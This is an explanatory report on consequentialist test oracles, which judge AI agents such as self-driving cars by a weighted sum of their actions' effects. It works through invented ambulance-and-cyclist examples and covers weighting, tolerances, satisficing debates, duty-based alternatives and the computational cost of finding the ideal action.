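# Consequentialist test oracles for AI agents: judging behaviour by a weighted sum of its effects

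## Test oracles, and why ethical behaviour is hard to give one

A test oracle is the rule or procedure that decides whether a system behaved correctly in a test. A consequentialist test oracle judges an AI agent, such as a self-driving car, a robot or a language-model assistant, by the effects of its actions. The tester works out how those actions changed the welfare of everyone they affected, multiplies each gain or loss by a weight and adds up the results. The agent fails if its total is too far below the best it could have achieved. This approach combines a long-standing problem in software engineering with an older one in moral philosophy, and it has difficulties from both.

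### What a test consists of

Every test has four parts: an input, the system under test, its output, and the oracle, which determines whether the output is correct. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) illustrates these with a function that should return true for leap years and false for all others. A tester feeds it the year 1900 and it returns false. Whoever writes the oracle needs to know that 1900 was not a leap year (a year that divides by 100 is not one, unless it also divides by 400). The rule here is short and public, but for most real programs nobody knows the right outputs in advance, and working them out by hand takes a lot of effort. Testers call this the oracle problem.

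The term "test oracle" goes back to a 1978 paper by William Howden. The fullest formal treatment cited here is *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues. It describes a test as a sequence of stimuli and responses. The stimuli include the tester's inputs and anything in the environment that can alter the system's behaviour. The responses include anything an observer can measure, such as running time or power consumption. An oracle is a function that maps such a sequence to true or false. The function may be partial, meaning that it gives no verdict for some sequences.

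Barr and colleagues define how good an oracle is by comparing it with a "ground truth", an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer. A real oracle is sound if everything it accepts is right, and complete if it accepts everything that is right. They concede that nobody can know the ground truth except in the most trivial cases, and that an oracle cannot in general be both sound and complete.

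Testers therefore use substitutes. Of the 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 that Barr and colleagues collected, 317 dealt with oracles based on a formal specification and 245 with oracles derived from something else, such as an earlier version of the program. Another 76 dealt with obvious faults like crashes, and 56 with how to cope when no automated oracle exists and a person has to judge the output. One derived technique that matters later in this report is the metamorphic relation, a required relation between a system's outputs on two related inputs. A tester can check it without knowing the right output for either input. For instance, the leap-year function should give the same answer for any year and for the year 400 years later.

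Mughal and Bilal classify oracles by what one could cite to defend a verdict, a criterion that Barr and colleagues did not use. This could be a written specification, another program, criteria that a person supplied, or only what a language model learned in training. They reviewed 83 studies of oracles that language models wrote, or that consisted of a language model's own judgement. In just over half of the studies, the verdict rested on no specification. That may be tolerable when testing a sorting routine, but most of the difficulty in judging ethical conduct lies in defending the verdict.

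### Why conduct is harder to judge than output

*On Testing Ethical Autonomous Decision-Making* (Akintunde, Brandão and colleagues, King's College London, 2023) is the source of the consequentialist oracle described here. Its running example is a self-driving car in city traffic. Over a link between vehicles, the car receives data showing that an ambulance on an urgent call is approaching and how it is moving. The car can let the ambulance through, but perhaps only by hitting a kerb, damaging another vehicle or striking somebody on the road. It can also stay where it is, which delays the sick person in the ambulance. Each option affects the welfare of several parties, whom ethicists call "moral patients": the sick person, the people in the car, the people in other vehicles, and anyone else using the road.

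If the next lane is empty and the car still blocks the ambulance, few people would dispute that it fails the test. But when giving way makes somebody worse off, the tester has no agreed answer to compare the car's behaviour with. Akintunde and colleagues observe that people also face dilemmas in which each side has valid arguments.

Such disagreement is well documented for cars. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, describe a vehicle that cannot stop in time and must either hit two pedestrians or swerve and endanger its two passengers. The passengers may well think the car should protect them first, but the pedestrians are on a zebra crossing and obeying the traffic rules. Tang and colleagues conclude that there are no universal moral principles from which to build an oracle, because preferences vary between individuals and countries.

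Picking one moral theory doesn't settle the matter either, because moral theories are ambiguous in what they recommend. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) pointed this out in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, and attributed the ambiguity to how much depends on context. They also noted that a machine's designers, users and regulators each have their own reasons for wanting it to behave ethically, and that each group needs its own reassurance. A verdict that satisfies the designers may therefore not satisfy the regulators.

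A further complication is that autonomous systems are typically stochastic, as Akintunde and colleagues note. A vehicle might pull over correctly in nine runs of the same scene and block an ambulance in the tenth. An oracle that accepts or rejects single runs doesn't settle how many failures in a thousand are tolerable, which is also an ethical question. Barr and colleagues define a probabilistic oracle, which returns a number between 0 and 1 instead of a plain verdict, but that number is the probability that one given run was acceptable, so it helps little when a system's runs differ from one another.

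Systems that generate text, code or images raise the same problem in another form. *Ethics Testing* (Tan, Wang and Li, 2026) lists the missing oracle among the main obstacles to testing such systems for harm. Their output often mixes new content with a message explaining it, and a tester has to judge both.

Tang and colleagues try to do without a ground truth by using metamorphic relations. Their fairness relation fits the definition well. It takes two traffic scenes that differ only in, say, a pedestrian's age or gender, and requires the car to do the same thing in both, so no one has to say what the right manoeuvre is. Their other three relations require the car to be less likely to hit a human than a pet, to keep casualties to no more than the number of people in the emptier lane, and to be more likely to hit pedestrians who are breaking traffic rules than pedestrians who are obeying them.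 Unlike the fairness relation, each of these can be checked within a single scene and simply states a moral verdict. For the last relation, they cite a survey in which 86% of respondents would rather hit a girl crossing on red than an elderly woman crossing on green.

In a commercial driving simulator, Tang and colleagues set the car's speed so high that it could not avoid a collision, and it struck a pedestrian when it could have struck a boar. Almost everybody would call that a failure, so the oracle works here. The evidence is still weak, because the relation concerns probabilities and they present the case as an illustration, without a count of runs. Cases where the principles conflict are harder. Suppose that five people are crossing on red in one lane and one person is crossing on green in the other. The rule about traffic law, as Tang and colleagues write it, contains no condition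 on numbers, so it requires the car to be more likely to hit the five. The rule about casualties favours hitting the one. To get a verdict, somebody has to decide how much weight to give obeying the lights relative to a life.

Parashar, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SEED-SET*, accept that labels for ethical behaviour are lacking and use one stakeholder's preferences instead. Their method searches for informative test scenarios in power-grid allocation, fire rescue by drones and urban route planning. It first measures outcomes, such as cost or fire damage, and the stakeholder then chooses between pairs of them. In the experiments, a language model, GPT-4o, chose for the stakeholder, using a written description of the criteria. The method proposed up to twice as many of the best test cases as the alternatives tested. This result concerns search efficiency, and it depends on the assumption that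 the stakeholder reports preferences truthfully and keeps to a fixed standard. It does not show whether another stakeholder would accept the verdicts.

### Judging acts by their effects

Consequentialism is the family of ethical theories that judge an act by its consequences. Utilitarianism, the best-known member, counts changes in welfare and sums them over everyone affected. Its two main versions are act utilitarianism, which requires each act to produce the most welfare possible, and rule utilitarianism, which requires people to follow the rules that produce the most welfare, even when following them in a particular case does not. In the ambulance example, an act utilitarian would have the car cross a red light whenever that does more good than harm. A rule utilitarian would ask which general rule for cars that meet ambulances has the best results, and the answer might be to wait at red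 lights every time.

The weighted-sum oracle evaluates acts rather than rules, because it scores a particular course of action in a particular environment. *Testing Ethical Decision-Making in Autonomous Systems* (Mousavi, 2023), a set of slides by one of the six King's authors, labels it an oracle for act utilitarianism. Its weights depart from classical utilitarianism, which counts everyone's welfare equally.

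A weighted sum appeals to testers because it gives an answer in mixed cases by putting all the effects on one scale, whether the case is five people on red and one on green or a scraped car door against two minutes for a heart patient. Testers can also write the weights down. On Mughal and Bilal's scheme, a written table of weights would count as a specification whoever drew it up, because others can inspect it. Anyone who objects to a verdict can point to the weight that produced it, though that weight may still be wrong. Testers must also judge how large one party's loss is compared with another's, a judgement the fairness relation doesn't require.

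### The King's College framework

Akintunde and colleagues wanted a way of testing that works with whichever ethical theory a stakeholder holds, consequentialist or not. They also wanted it to treat the system under test as a black box, so that an outsider could use it on somebody else's product. The framework starts from an ethical model, a set of rules or values in a form that a computer can apply. A test generator uses the model to produce scenarios and runs them on the system. A conformance analyser then applies the oracle to the record of what the system did and gives each test a pass or a fail.

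Stakeholders then review a selection of the passes and fails and mark the verdicts they disagree with. Each disputed verdict becomes a counterexample to the ethical model, and a learning module adjusts the model to fit. The cycle repeats until nobody can find another counterexample. At that stage the oracle's verdicts and the stakeholders' opinions have converged, but a car may still be failing many of its tests.

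Each stakeholder can run the loop alone and arrive at a different model. The authors do not aim to resolve these disagreements, but the test cases give the parties specific examples to argue about. They particularly have in mind stakeholders with little power over how such systems are designed. A cyclists' group, for example, could state its concerns precisely and show where a car's behaviour conflicts with them.

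This is a sensible response to the missing ground truth, but it changes what a pass means. Barr and colleagues remark that, from a purely philosophical point of view, one could regard a human oracle as sound and complete, and that correctness then becomes "a subjective human assessment". The King's loop puts this view into practice. A pass at the end of it means that the car's behaviour is acceptable to this stakeholder, so far as the cases shown were representative. A model can agree with the stakeholder on forty reviewed scenes and still go badly wrong on a type of scene that was never reviewed. Akintunde and colleagues recognise this risk and ask for a selection that represents the system's overall behaviour, but do not say how to make one.

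The generator tries to find faults by looking for varied scenes in which a violation would be clear, such as a car failing to yield when the road code requires it to. It also checks the ethical model itself by steering the car into dilemmas, where the available actions have similar ethical standing.

Philosophers have objected to testing by dilemma. In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, LaCroix (2022) argues that researchers who use trolley-style problems to validate the decisions of autonomous vehicles misapply the thought experiments and misunderstand their purpose. (In the trolley problem, somebody has to choose whether to divert a runaway trolley from a track with five people on it to a track with one.) The objection is strongest against certifying a car because it resolved a dilemma in the approved way. It is weaker against the King's use of a dilemma, which is to find out whether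 the stakeholder really accepts what the model implies. The two uses are easy to confuse because the same dilemma also produces a pass or a fail for the car.

The framework comes with three templates for the ethical model:

- In the duty template, each kind of action has a value of its own, and the oracle compares the agent's last action with the ideal one.
- In the consequence template, the value of a course of action comes from a weighted sum of its effects on the affected parties, and the agent passes if it comes within a set tolerance of the ideal.
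- In the virtue template, the standard is the recorded or modelled behaviour of an exemplary agent (a "robotic saint"; for the car, an idealised driver learned from driving logs), and the oracle measures how closely the tested agent resembles it.

Akintunde and colleagues call their paper an initial proposal, and it contains no experiments. They planned to build the framework for autonomous vehicles and were developing a simulator in which stakeholders could watch the scenarios. In slides from a talk in March 2023, Mousavi describes the project as ongoing joint work and refers to a bachelor's thesis at King's, but gives no results. The first author's publication list on the bibliography site dblp (dblp's *Michael Akintunde*, last updated in May 2024) includes later work on trust in systems of several agents but nothing further on testing ethics. No implementation or trial by any of the six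 has been found, though one of the other five may have published something less visible. Evidence on how such an oracle performs therefore has to come from other people's work.

Mousavi's slides list the problems the group saw as unsolved. Somebody has to assign the values, which may not fall into a single order from worst to best. Somebody also has to find the ideal course of action to measure the agent against, and the slides suggest using surrogate models (simplified stand-ins) for this. The slides leave the size of the tolerance to "domain knowledge".

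## The definition, worked through with numbers

Akintunde and colleagues state the consequentialist template in one row of a table. It uses a simple model of an agent from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence. The tester supplies percepts, meaning whatever reaches the agent through its sensors or data links, and the agent responds with actions. The test input, written α, is a sequence of at least one percept. The output, β, is the whole sequence of actions that the tester observes. An objective, Obj, assigns a value to actions in a given environment, env. The agent passes if

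Obj(ideal after α, env) − Obj(β after α, env) ≤ ε

The ideal is the highest-value course of action open to the agent, so the left-hand side is the gap in value between the best the agent could have done and what it did. The tolerance, ε (epsilon), is the largest gap that still counts as a pass. The formula includes the environment because the same action has different effects in different places. For example, braking hard harms nobody on an empty road but may kill a motorcyclist who is following behind.

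Akintunde and colleagues give the weighted sum only in words. Written out for n affected parties, it is

Obj(β, env) = w₁·u₁(β, env) + w₂·u₂(β, env) + … + wₙ·uₙ(β, env)

The subscripts label the parties. The term u₁(β, env) is the effect on party 1, which is positive if the agent's actions leave that party better off and negative if they leave it worse off. The weight w₁ multiplies this effect. If one party has a weight of 2 and another a weight of 1, a loss to the first counts as much as a loss twice as large to the second.

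The oracle also sums over time, comparing the accumulated value of all the agent's actions with that of the ideal sequence. Each u therefore covers all the run's effects on that party, and an early harm stays in the total however well the agent behaves afterwards.

### An ambulance, a parked car and a cyclist

Akintunde and colleagues give no figures for this template, so the figures in this example are invented. A self-driving car is in a narrow street with an ambulance behind it. It can hold its lane, which delays the person in the ambulance. It can mount the kerb, which jolts its passenger and scrapes a parked car. Or it can squeeze past a cyclist, which knocks the cyclist off their bike. The effects are in points of welfare, relative to the case where the ambulance gets through and nobody is worse off. Every weight is 1 and ε is 6.

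| Course of action | Effects | Total | Gap | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the lane | Person in the ambulance −20 | −20 | 15 | Fail |
| Mount the kerb | Parked-car owner −4, passenger −1 | −5 | 0 | Pass |
| Squeeze past the cyclist | Cyclist −10 | −10 | 5 | Pass |

Mounting the kerb is the ideal. Squeezing past the cyclist is worse but within the tolerance, and holding the lane is far outside it.

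Suppose the tester thinks cyclists deserve extra protection because they have no bodywork around them, and gives the cyclist a weight of w. Squeezing past then has a total of −10w and a gap of 10w − 5. The gap is within 6 only if w is at most 1.1, so a tester who counts the cyclist's losses at 1.2 times everybody else's fails a car that a tester who weights everyone equally would pass. The verdict on holding the lane is much less sensitive to the weights. To reverse it by changing one weight, the tester would have to count the person in the ambulance at 0.55 or less. A tester can calculate these break-even weights for every verdict, and publishing them would show critics which verdicts a small change in weight would reverse.

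Changing a weight can also change which action is the ideal. Suppose the tester gives the parked-car owner, who loses only property, a weight of 5. Mounting the kerb then totals −21, and squeezing past the cyclist becomes the ideal at −10. A car that scrapes a door to spare a cyclist now fails by a wide margin. Most people would reject that verdict, but nothing in the template rules it out. If the tester also doubles the cyclist's weight, the totals are −20 for holding the lane, −21 for mounting the kerb and −20 for squeezing past, so this oracle passes the car whichever of the three it chooses.

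### What the numbers are measured in

Adding the same constant to every total doesn't change the gaps. With 100 added, the totals are 80, 95 and 90, and the gaps are still 15, 0 and 5. Testers therefore don't have to agree on where zero lies. Norcross (2006), in *The Scalar Approach to Utilitarianism*, suggests giving each being a positive number if its conscious experience is better than no experience and a negative one if it is worse. The table instead sets zero at an ambulance getting through at nobody's expense. Moving one party's zero adds that party's weight times the shift to every option's total, so the gaps stay the same as long as the same parties appear in every option.

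If the tester instead multiplies all the weights by ten, the totals become −200, −50 and −100. Squeezing past the cyclist now has a gap of 50 and fails, even though the parties' weights relative to one another haven't changed. Raising ε to 60 restores the old verdict. The tolerance is therefore an amount of weighted welfare, and a reader can't interpret "ε = 6" without knowing the scale of the weights. The tolerance is easier to judge when the tester expresses it as a harm. In the example, a tolerance of 6 is slightly more than the scraped car and the jolted passenger together, and slightly more than half of the cyclist's fall.

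With a fixed tolerance, the verdict also depends on where the tester ends one test and starts the next. Suppose a car meets three ambulances in one drive and falls 5 points short each time. The car passes if each encounter is a separate test, but fails if the whole drive is one test, because the gaps add up to 15.

### How far short of the best is acceptable

With ε at zero, the oracle applies maximising consequentialism, on which an act is right only if it produces at least as much good as any alternative. Only mounting the kerb would pass. Critics find this standard too demanding for people. In an example Norcross discusses, a doctor hears of an epidemic in a remote village. Going there would do the most good but put the doctor at great risk, and most people think it would not be wrong to stay at home. Michael Slote proposed satisficing consequentialism in 1984 to make room for such judgements.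 It accepts any act whose consequences are good enough, and an oracle with a positive ε applies this standard.

The doctor's case is a poor reason to give a car any tolerance. The doctor may stay at home because the sacrifice would be the doctor's own, but a car has no life or projects to give up, and the sum already includes what its passenger loses. A better reason is that the estimates are rough. If the cyclist's loss could be anywhere between 7 and 13, a tester shouldn't fail a car for a gap of one point. On this view, ε should match the likely error in the estimates and shrink as they improve.

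"Good enough" can mean above some absolute level or reasonably close to the best available option. The oracle uses the second meaning, and the difference matters when all the options are bad. If the best total in a scene is −50, the car fails a rule with a minimum of −8 whatever it does, but it passes the oracle if it chooses the least bad option. *Satisficing and Substantive Values* (2014) defends the absolute-level form as very attractive when the values at stake are subjective ones such as happiness, but that defence doesn't support the form the oracle uses.

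Slote also suggested defining "good enough" as a percentage of the best possible result. A percentage avoids the problem with multiplied weights, but the verdict again depends on where zero lies. Suppose the car must achieve 90% of the ideal's value. With 100 added to the totals in the table, the threshold is 85.5, so squeezing past the cyclist passes at 90 and holding the lane fails at 80. With 1,000 added, the threshold is 895.5, and holding the lane passes at 980. With the original negative totals, the threshold is 90% of −5, or −4.5, so even the ideal fails.

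A tester could instead divide the gap by the range from the best option's score to the worst's. Neither change of scale affects the result, but one very bad option makes all the others look good. If the car could also have driven into a bus queue, losing 300 points, holding the lane would fall short of the best option by only about 5% of the range.

Whatever the formula, satisficing permits some harm that the agent could easily have avoided. Bradley (2006), in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, formulates several versions of the view and argues that each allows an agent to bring about a worse outcome to prevent a better one. Slater (2023), in *Satisficers Still Get Away with Murder!*, retells a case by Tim Mulgan. A trolley with ten people on board is heading for a cliff. An agent can stop it by pushing a heavy sandbag onto the track, or by shooting a bystander called Bob so that his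 body falls onto the track. If the agent shoots Bob, ten people live and one dies, which is roughly 90% of the possible good, so a 90% rule allows it.

The King's oracle would pass the shooting only if ε were at least as large as the loss of one life, and a sensible tester would not set it that high. An oracle with a smaller ε can still pass behaviour that causes smaller, avoidable harms. If the car in the example had a fourth option, pulling into an empty bus bay without harming anyone, the ideal would be 0 and mounting the kerb would have a gap of 5. With ε at 6, the car would pass even though it scraped somebody's door when it could have used the bus bay.

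Some defenders of satisficing have tried to fix it by taking effort into account. Richard Yetter Chappell's version requires an agent to do at least as much good as it could with a reasonable amount of effort. If the agent makes more than a reasonable effort, it must do as much good as it can with the effort it makes. This rules out shooting Bob when pushing the sandbag is no harder. Slater responds by changing the case so that the sandbag is slightly harder to push. Shooting Bob is then the most good the agent can do with the effort it makes, so Chappell's version permits it.

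Effort means little for a car that can steer into a bay as easily as onto a kerb, but a tester could still check for needless harm by failing any course of action if an available alternative would have left somebody better off and nobody worse off. This check needs no weights, and it catches both the shooting and the scraped door beside the empty bay, but it is fragile in much the same way as Chappell's repair. If the passenger loses 1.5 points to the delay of pulling into the bay, against 1 to the jolt on the kerb, then choosing the bay leaves somebody worse off and the check no longer applies. The gap between the two options is 3.5, so the car passes.

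Norcross rejects any threshold between right and wrong. Suppose people must give 10% of their income to charity. One man is wavering between 9% and 10%, another between 11% and 12%, and the extra 1% is $5,000 for each. A utilitarian has equal reason to persuade either man to give more, although only the first would go from acting wrongly to acting rightly. Norcross concludes that consequentialists should judge how much better or worse one act is than another, without dividing acts into right and wrong. He calls this scalar utilitarianism.

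The argument applies directly to software teams that work towards a pass rate. Suppose engineers have time to fix one of two faults, which occur equally often. Fixing the first would reduce the gap from 7 to 5, and fixing the second would reduce it from 15 to 9. Only the first fix turns a fail into a pass, but the second prevents three times as much harm. A scalar oracle would report only the gaps. Somebody still has to make a yes-or-no decision about whether the car may go on the road, so testers have good reason to report both the gaps and the verdicts.

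In *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance*, a later reply to critics, Norcross (2025) offers an account of how people can still use the word "right". On this account, an act is right if it is at least as good as the "appropriate alternative", a single option picked out by the context of the conversation. Norcross is writing about ordinary moral talk, but a tester could also use a benchmark action, instead of a number, as the standard. The standard "at least as good as squeezing past the cyclist" gives the same verdicts as the table, even if all the weights are ten times larger.

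Another of Norcross's examples fits the empty bus bay. Somebody at a panel of 100 buttons presses button 99 and causes a victim terrible pain, when button 0 would have caused none. Norcross argues that button 0 would be the benchmark in nearly any context, because pressing it is just as easy and free of risk. By the same reasoning, the bay is the benchmark for the car, so mounting the kerb fails. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong objects that reasonable people could easily disagree about which alternative is appropriate, and that Norcross needs to explain what makes it appropriate. A tester who names a benchmark therefore solves the problem of units but still has to make the ethical choice.

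### The duty-based oracle on the same street

The duty template from the same paper needs fewer numbers. Its objective takes only an action, not an environment, and its values can come from any set with distances between its members. The simplest such set has three values: forbidden, neutral and obligatory. For the ambulance scene, Akintunde and colleagues assign −1 to not giving way, −0.5 to damaging a car and −2 to hitting a person. They say a car should fail if it blocks the ambulance only to avoid damaging another vehicle, and pass if it blocks the ambulance because giving way would kill or seriously injure a pedestrian. The gap in the failing case is 0.5, so ε has to be smaller than that.

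With these values and an ε of 0.4, mounting the kerb is again the ideal, and holding the lane fails with a gap of 0.5. But squeezing past the cyclist, which passed when judged by its consequences, now fails with a gap of 1.5. If the car can't reach the kerb, the two oracles give opposite verdicts. The duty-based oracle makes holding the lane the ideal and fails the car for hitting the cyclist, while the consequentialist oracle, with equal weights, does the reverse.

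The reason is that the duty-based oracle assigns values to types of act. Hitting a person has a value of −2 whether the result is a bruise or a death, and not giving way has a value of −1 whether the person in the ambulance has a heart attack or a sprained wrist. If it is a sprained wrist and the delay subtracts only 1 point, the consequentialist oracle's ideal changes to holding the lane, but the duty-based verdicts stay the same. The duty-based oracle can also miss a harm entirely. If the car passes close enough to frighten the cyclist into a ditch but touches nobody, it has broken none of the three rules the paper gives values to. However, a tester using the duty-based oracle only has to record which kind of act took place, not forecast anyone's injuries.

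Judging only the last action misses earlier harms. Suppose the car knocks the cyclist over, drives on and then pulls in for an ambulance. If the record ends there, the last action is giving way, so the car passes the test. A tester could avoid this by applying the oracle after every action. The consequentialist template makes that unnecessary because it adds up the effects of the whole run.

The group had evidently not settled these details. In Mousavi's slides, the act-utilitarian oracle judges only the last action too, and the duty-based example gives killing and damaging a car the same value, −1. The act-utilitarian example sets killing at −100 in every environment and giving way at +10 where it involves no damage to other cars. A value that is the same in every environment doesn't depend on consequences, so that part of the example is a duty. The slides also take the absolute difference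 between the ideal's value and the car's, which matters only if the tester's supposed ideal is not the best option. If the car then does much better than the ideal, the version in the slides fails it, whereas the version in the paper passes it.

### What the tester still has to decide

The tester must decide who counts before applying the formula. The people in the scene are the obvious candidates, but Norcross would count every being with conscious experience and give animals' interests equal consideration, so a dog on the pavement would count too. Leaving a party out is the same as giving it a weight of zero. If the tester ignores the parked-car owner because nobody was in the car, mounting the kerb loses only 1 point, and squeezing past the cyclist fails with a gap of 9. Adding parties can also change the result. Suppose that after the scrape the car blocks the road, and thirty drivers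 behind it lose 0.2 points each. Mounting the kerb now has a total of −11, and knocking over the cyclist is the ideal.

The unit of effect is also open. Akintunde and colleagues mention happiness in one place and damage in another, and these can differ, since an expensive dent may bother its owner very little. The choice of unit affects what the weights mean, because only the product of weight and effect enters the sum. Recording the cyclist's injuries in a unit half as large doubles the number, which changes the sum exactly as doubling the cyclist's weight would. A tester's claim to have weighted everybody equally therefore has no definite meaning until the tester specifies how one party's points compare with another's, which is an interpersonal comparison.

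Research on decisions with several criteria includes methods for choosing weights, but *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) points out that they assume a human who can supply preferences. An automated test that generates and scores scenarios by itself runs without such a person. Parashar and colleagues avoid fixing the weights in advance by using the stakeholder's choices to estimate the whole function that maps the system's policy and the scenario to an ethical score.

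No choice of weights can make certain compromises score highest, as *Information-Theoretic Aggregation* also notes. Suppose a car has three options: one driver loses 10 points, the other loses 10, or each loses 6. Neither of the first two options is better for both drivers than the even split. Yet with any positive weights, at least one of them has a higher total, so the even split is never the ideal. With equal weights, it falls only 2 points short of the ideal and would pass on the running example's scale, but only because of the tolerance. Some non-linear ways of combining the effects can make it the ideal.

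Finally, the tester has to decide how long to keep counting effects. The −20 for the person in the ambulance makes sense if the tester looks at that person's health a month later. At the end of a two-minute simulation, the person has only been delayed, which might be worth −1. Holding the lane is then the ideal, mounting the kerb passes with a gap of 4, and squeezing past the cyclist fails with a gap of 9. The car that failed for blocking the ambulance now passes with the best possible score, although it drove the same way and every weight is still 1.

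## Finding the best available action and predicting its effects

In the examples so far, the tester had a short list of options and the effects of each. In a real test, somebody has to work out what else the car could have done and how each alternative would have affected everyone in the street.

### How hard the search is

Finding the best action is easy when the agent is given the possible actions and their values. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) studies how fast the computation that moral theories require grows with the size of the problem. In its simplest case, an agent has a list of n actions and can look up the value of each in a single step. It finds the best action by going through the list once, which takes n lookups. If each value is a sum over several parties, the agent may need one lookup per action per party. Choosing among twenty manoeuvres that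 affect fifty people would then take 1,000 lookups, which is trivial for a computer.

Finding the best action is harder when the agent can do several things in one test, because the value of a combination may not equal the sum of its parts. In Stenseke's salad bar example, sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple taste good separately but awful together. Likewise, slowing down and moving left might let an ambulance through when neither would alone. The tester therefore has to evaluate every combination. Four actions give 15 combinations, and n actions give 2ⁿ − 1. With 30 actions there are over a billion, which would take 34 years to evaluate at one per second. A computer that evaluated a billion combinations per second would need 13 days for 50 actions and more than 36 years for 60.

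Order matters too, since signalling protects a cyclist only if the car signals before moving across. If different orders count as different plans, four actions give 64 possible plans and ten give almost 9.9 million. Limiting plans to at most two actions greatly reduces the total, which then grows only with the square of the number of available actions.

Complexity theorists call a problem tractable if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of its size, such as n² or n³. They sort problems into classes:

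- P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve within that limit.
- NP contains those where a computer can check a proposed solution within the limit, though finding one may take far longer.
- #P contains the corresponding counting problems, which ask how many solutions exist.
- PSPACE allows any amount of time but limits the memory to a fixed power of the problem's size, and EXPSPACE lets the memory grow exponentially.

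A problem is "hard" for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and "complete" if it also belongs to the class. Nobody has proved that NP contains any problems outside P, but Stenseke, like most computer scientists, assumes it does.

Uncertainty adds a separate difficulty. A common way to model it is a Bayesian network, a diagram of events with arrows from causes to effects and a probability for each effect given its causes. In Stenseke's example, a public holiday affects how many operators are on duty at a railway station, which affects how stressed they are, which affects the chance of a runaway trolley. For decisions in sequence, the usual model is a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to various next states with fixed probabilities. In a partially observable process the agent sees only part of the current state. Stenseke collects these results:

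| Problem | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Best of n listed actions, values supplied | n lookups |
| Best combination of up to n actions | Grows as 2ⁿ |
| Best ordered plan of up to n different actions | Grows as n! (n × (n−1) × … × 1) |
| Exact probability of an event in a Bayesian network | #P-complete |
| Approximate probability of the event | NP-hard |
| Finite Markov decision process | From easy (within P) to EXPSPACE-complete, depending on the variant |
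| Finite, partially observable process | PSPACE-complete |
| Partially observable process with no end point | Undecidable: no algorithm can solve every case |

Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. That follows if a perfect machine must find the exact optimum in every possible case, because these results describe the worst cases. He accepts that small problems remain manageable and that some networks with a simple structure can be solved quickly. Unlike the car, a tester can compute for days after the event and, having built the scene, knows what is behind each parked van. The results are a bigger problem for tests of a language-model assistant that can send any message or run any command, because nobody can list all its options.

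Complexity results also help explain why duty-based oracles are attractive. Stenseke cites 2020 work by Lindner and colleagues showing that checking an existing plan against a set of duties takes time proportional to the size of the problem, whereas checking it against a utilitarian principle is PSPACE-complete, because the checker has to show that no better plan exists.

### Testing against an imperfect ideal

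Researchers who test planning software face the same difficulty. *Debugging a Policy* (Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues, 2022) tests policies, which are rules that choose an action in every state. It counts a state as a bug if some other policy would do better from there, so that unavoidable failures don't count. This is the consequentialist oracle with a tolerance of zero. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) notes that deciding whether a state is a bug is as hard as finding an optimal plan.

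Steinmetz and colleagues therefore look for any plan that beats the policy, even if it is not the best one. Such a reference plan is enough to prove a failure, because if it beats the car by more than ε, the best plan does too.

A pass is less secure. Let V\* be the value of the true ideal, R the value of the reference plan and V the value of what the car did. The reference falls short of the ideal by δ (delta), so V\* − R = δ. The car passes if R − V ≤ ε. The true gap is the sum of the two differences:

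V\* − V = (V\* − R) + (R − V) ≤ δ + ε

In the ambulance example, suppose the tester overlooks the empty bus bay, where the car could have stopped without harming anyone. The tester then uses mounting the kerb, at −5, as the reference, but the true ideal is 0, so δ is 5. Squeezing past the cyclist, at −10, passes because its apparent gap of 5 is within the tolerance of 6. Its true gap is 10, which exceeds the tolerance but is within the guaranteed limit of 6 + 5 = 11.

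A tester who knew δ could subtract it from the tolerance, but would then already know the ideal's value. An upper limit on the ideal is often easier to find. If no option can do better than letting the ambulance through without making anyone worse off, the ideal is at most 0. Mounting the kerb is then at most 6 points worse than the best available action, so it passes even if the tester doesn't know about the bus bay. Such a limit can confirm passes but not failures, because the ideal may be well below it.

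Errors in the values can also produce a δ. *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding* (2022) proves that if the estimated value of every policy is within e of the truth, the policy that looks best is at most 2e worse than the best one. At worst, the estimates make the best policy look e worse than it is and the chosen one look e better. The same reasoning applies when the tester also has to estimate the value of what the car did. If the car passes, the true gap is at most ε + 2e, and if it fails, the true gap is above ε − 2e. With an error of 3 points and a tolerance of 6, a car that passes could be 12 points short of the ideal, but a car that fails certainly had a better option. A tolerance of 2e is therefore the smallest that never fails a car for taking the best available action. These bounds assume that the error limit holds for every option, including those the tester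 didn't think of.

*Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing* (Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann, 2026) shows how much a weak reference can hide. Its experiments used 20 intermediate versions from training as rivals to the policy under test. A rival that never reaches the goal can still help, because the tester can splice a good stretch of its route into another plan. In Blocksworld, a standard puzzle about stacking blocks, the best earlier method found a better plan in 33% of the states from which the policy reached its goal. Adding the rivals raised this to 77%. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing crates, the figure stayed at 28.5%. Nobody knows how many faults remain undetected in either puzzle. The experiments also compared plans on a measure that the puzzle's rules define exactly, so a tester who has to estimate people's losses can expect to do worse.

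Model checkers and search programs can also provide reference plans. For small models, a model checker can compute the exact value of every action in every state. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) uses these values to test a language model's explanations of decisions. In larger settings, a search program can look for any plan that reaches the goal. The planner in *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (2025) doesn't need a description of how the environment works, but it does need to observe the state that a sequence of actions leads to, which usually requires a simulator.

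### Expected value and discounting

Even with a complete list of options, the tester rarely knows for certain what each would have led to. The standard answer is to use expected value, which Card and Smith (2020) set out in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*. For each action, the tester multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products. The best action has the highest sum.

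Card and Smith then split the sum over time. If v₁ is the expected value of the state of the world one step after the action, v₂ the expected value two steps after it, and so on, the action's value is

v₁ + γ·v₂ + γ²·v₃ + …

The discount factor, γ (gamma), lies between 0 and 1. At 0, only the immediate result counts. At 1, all times count equally.

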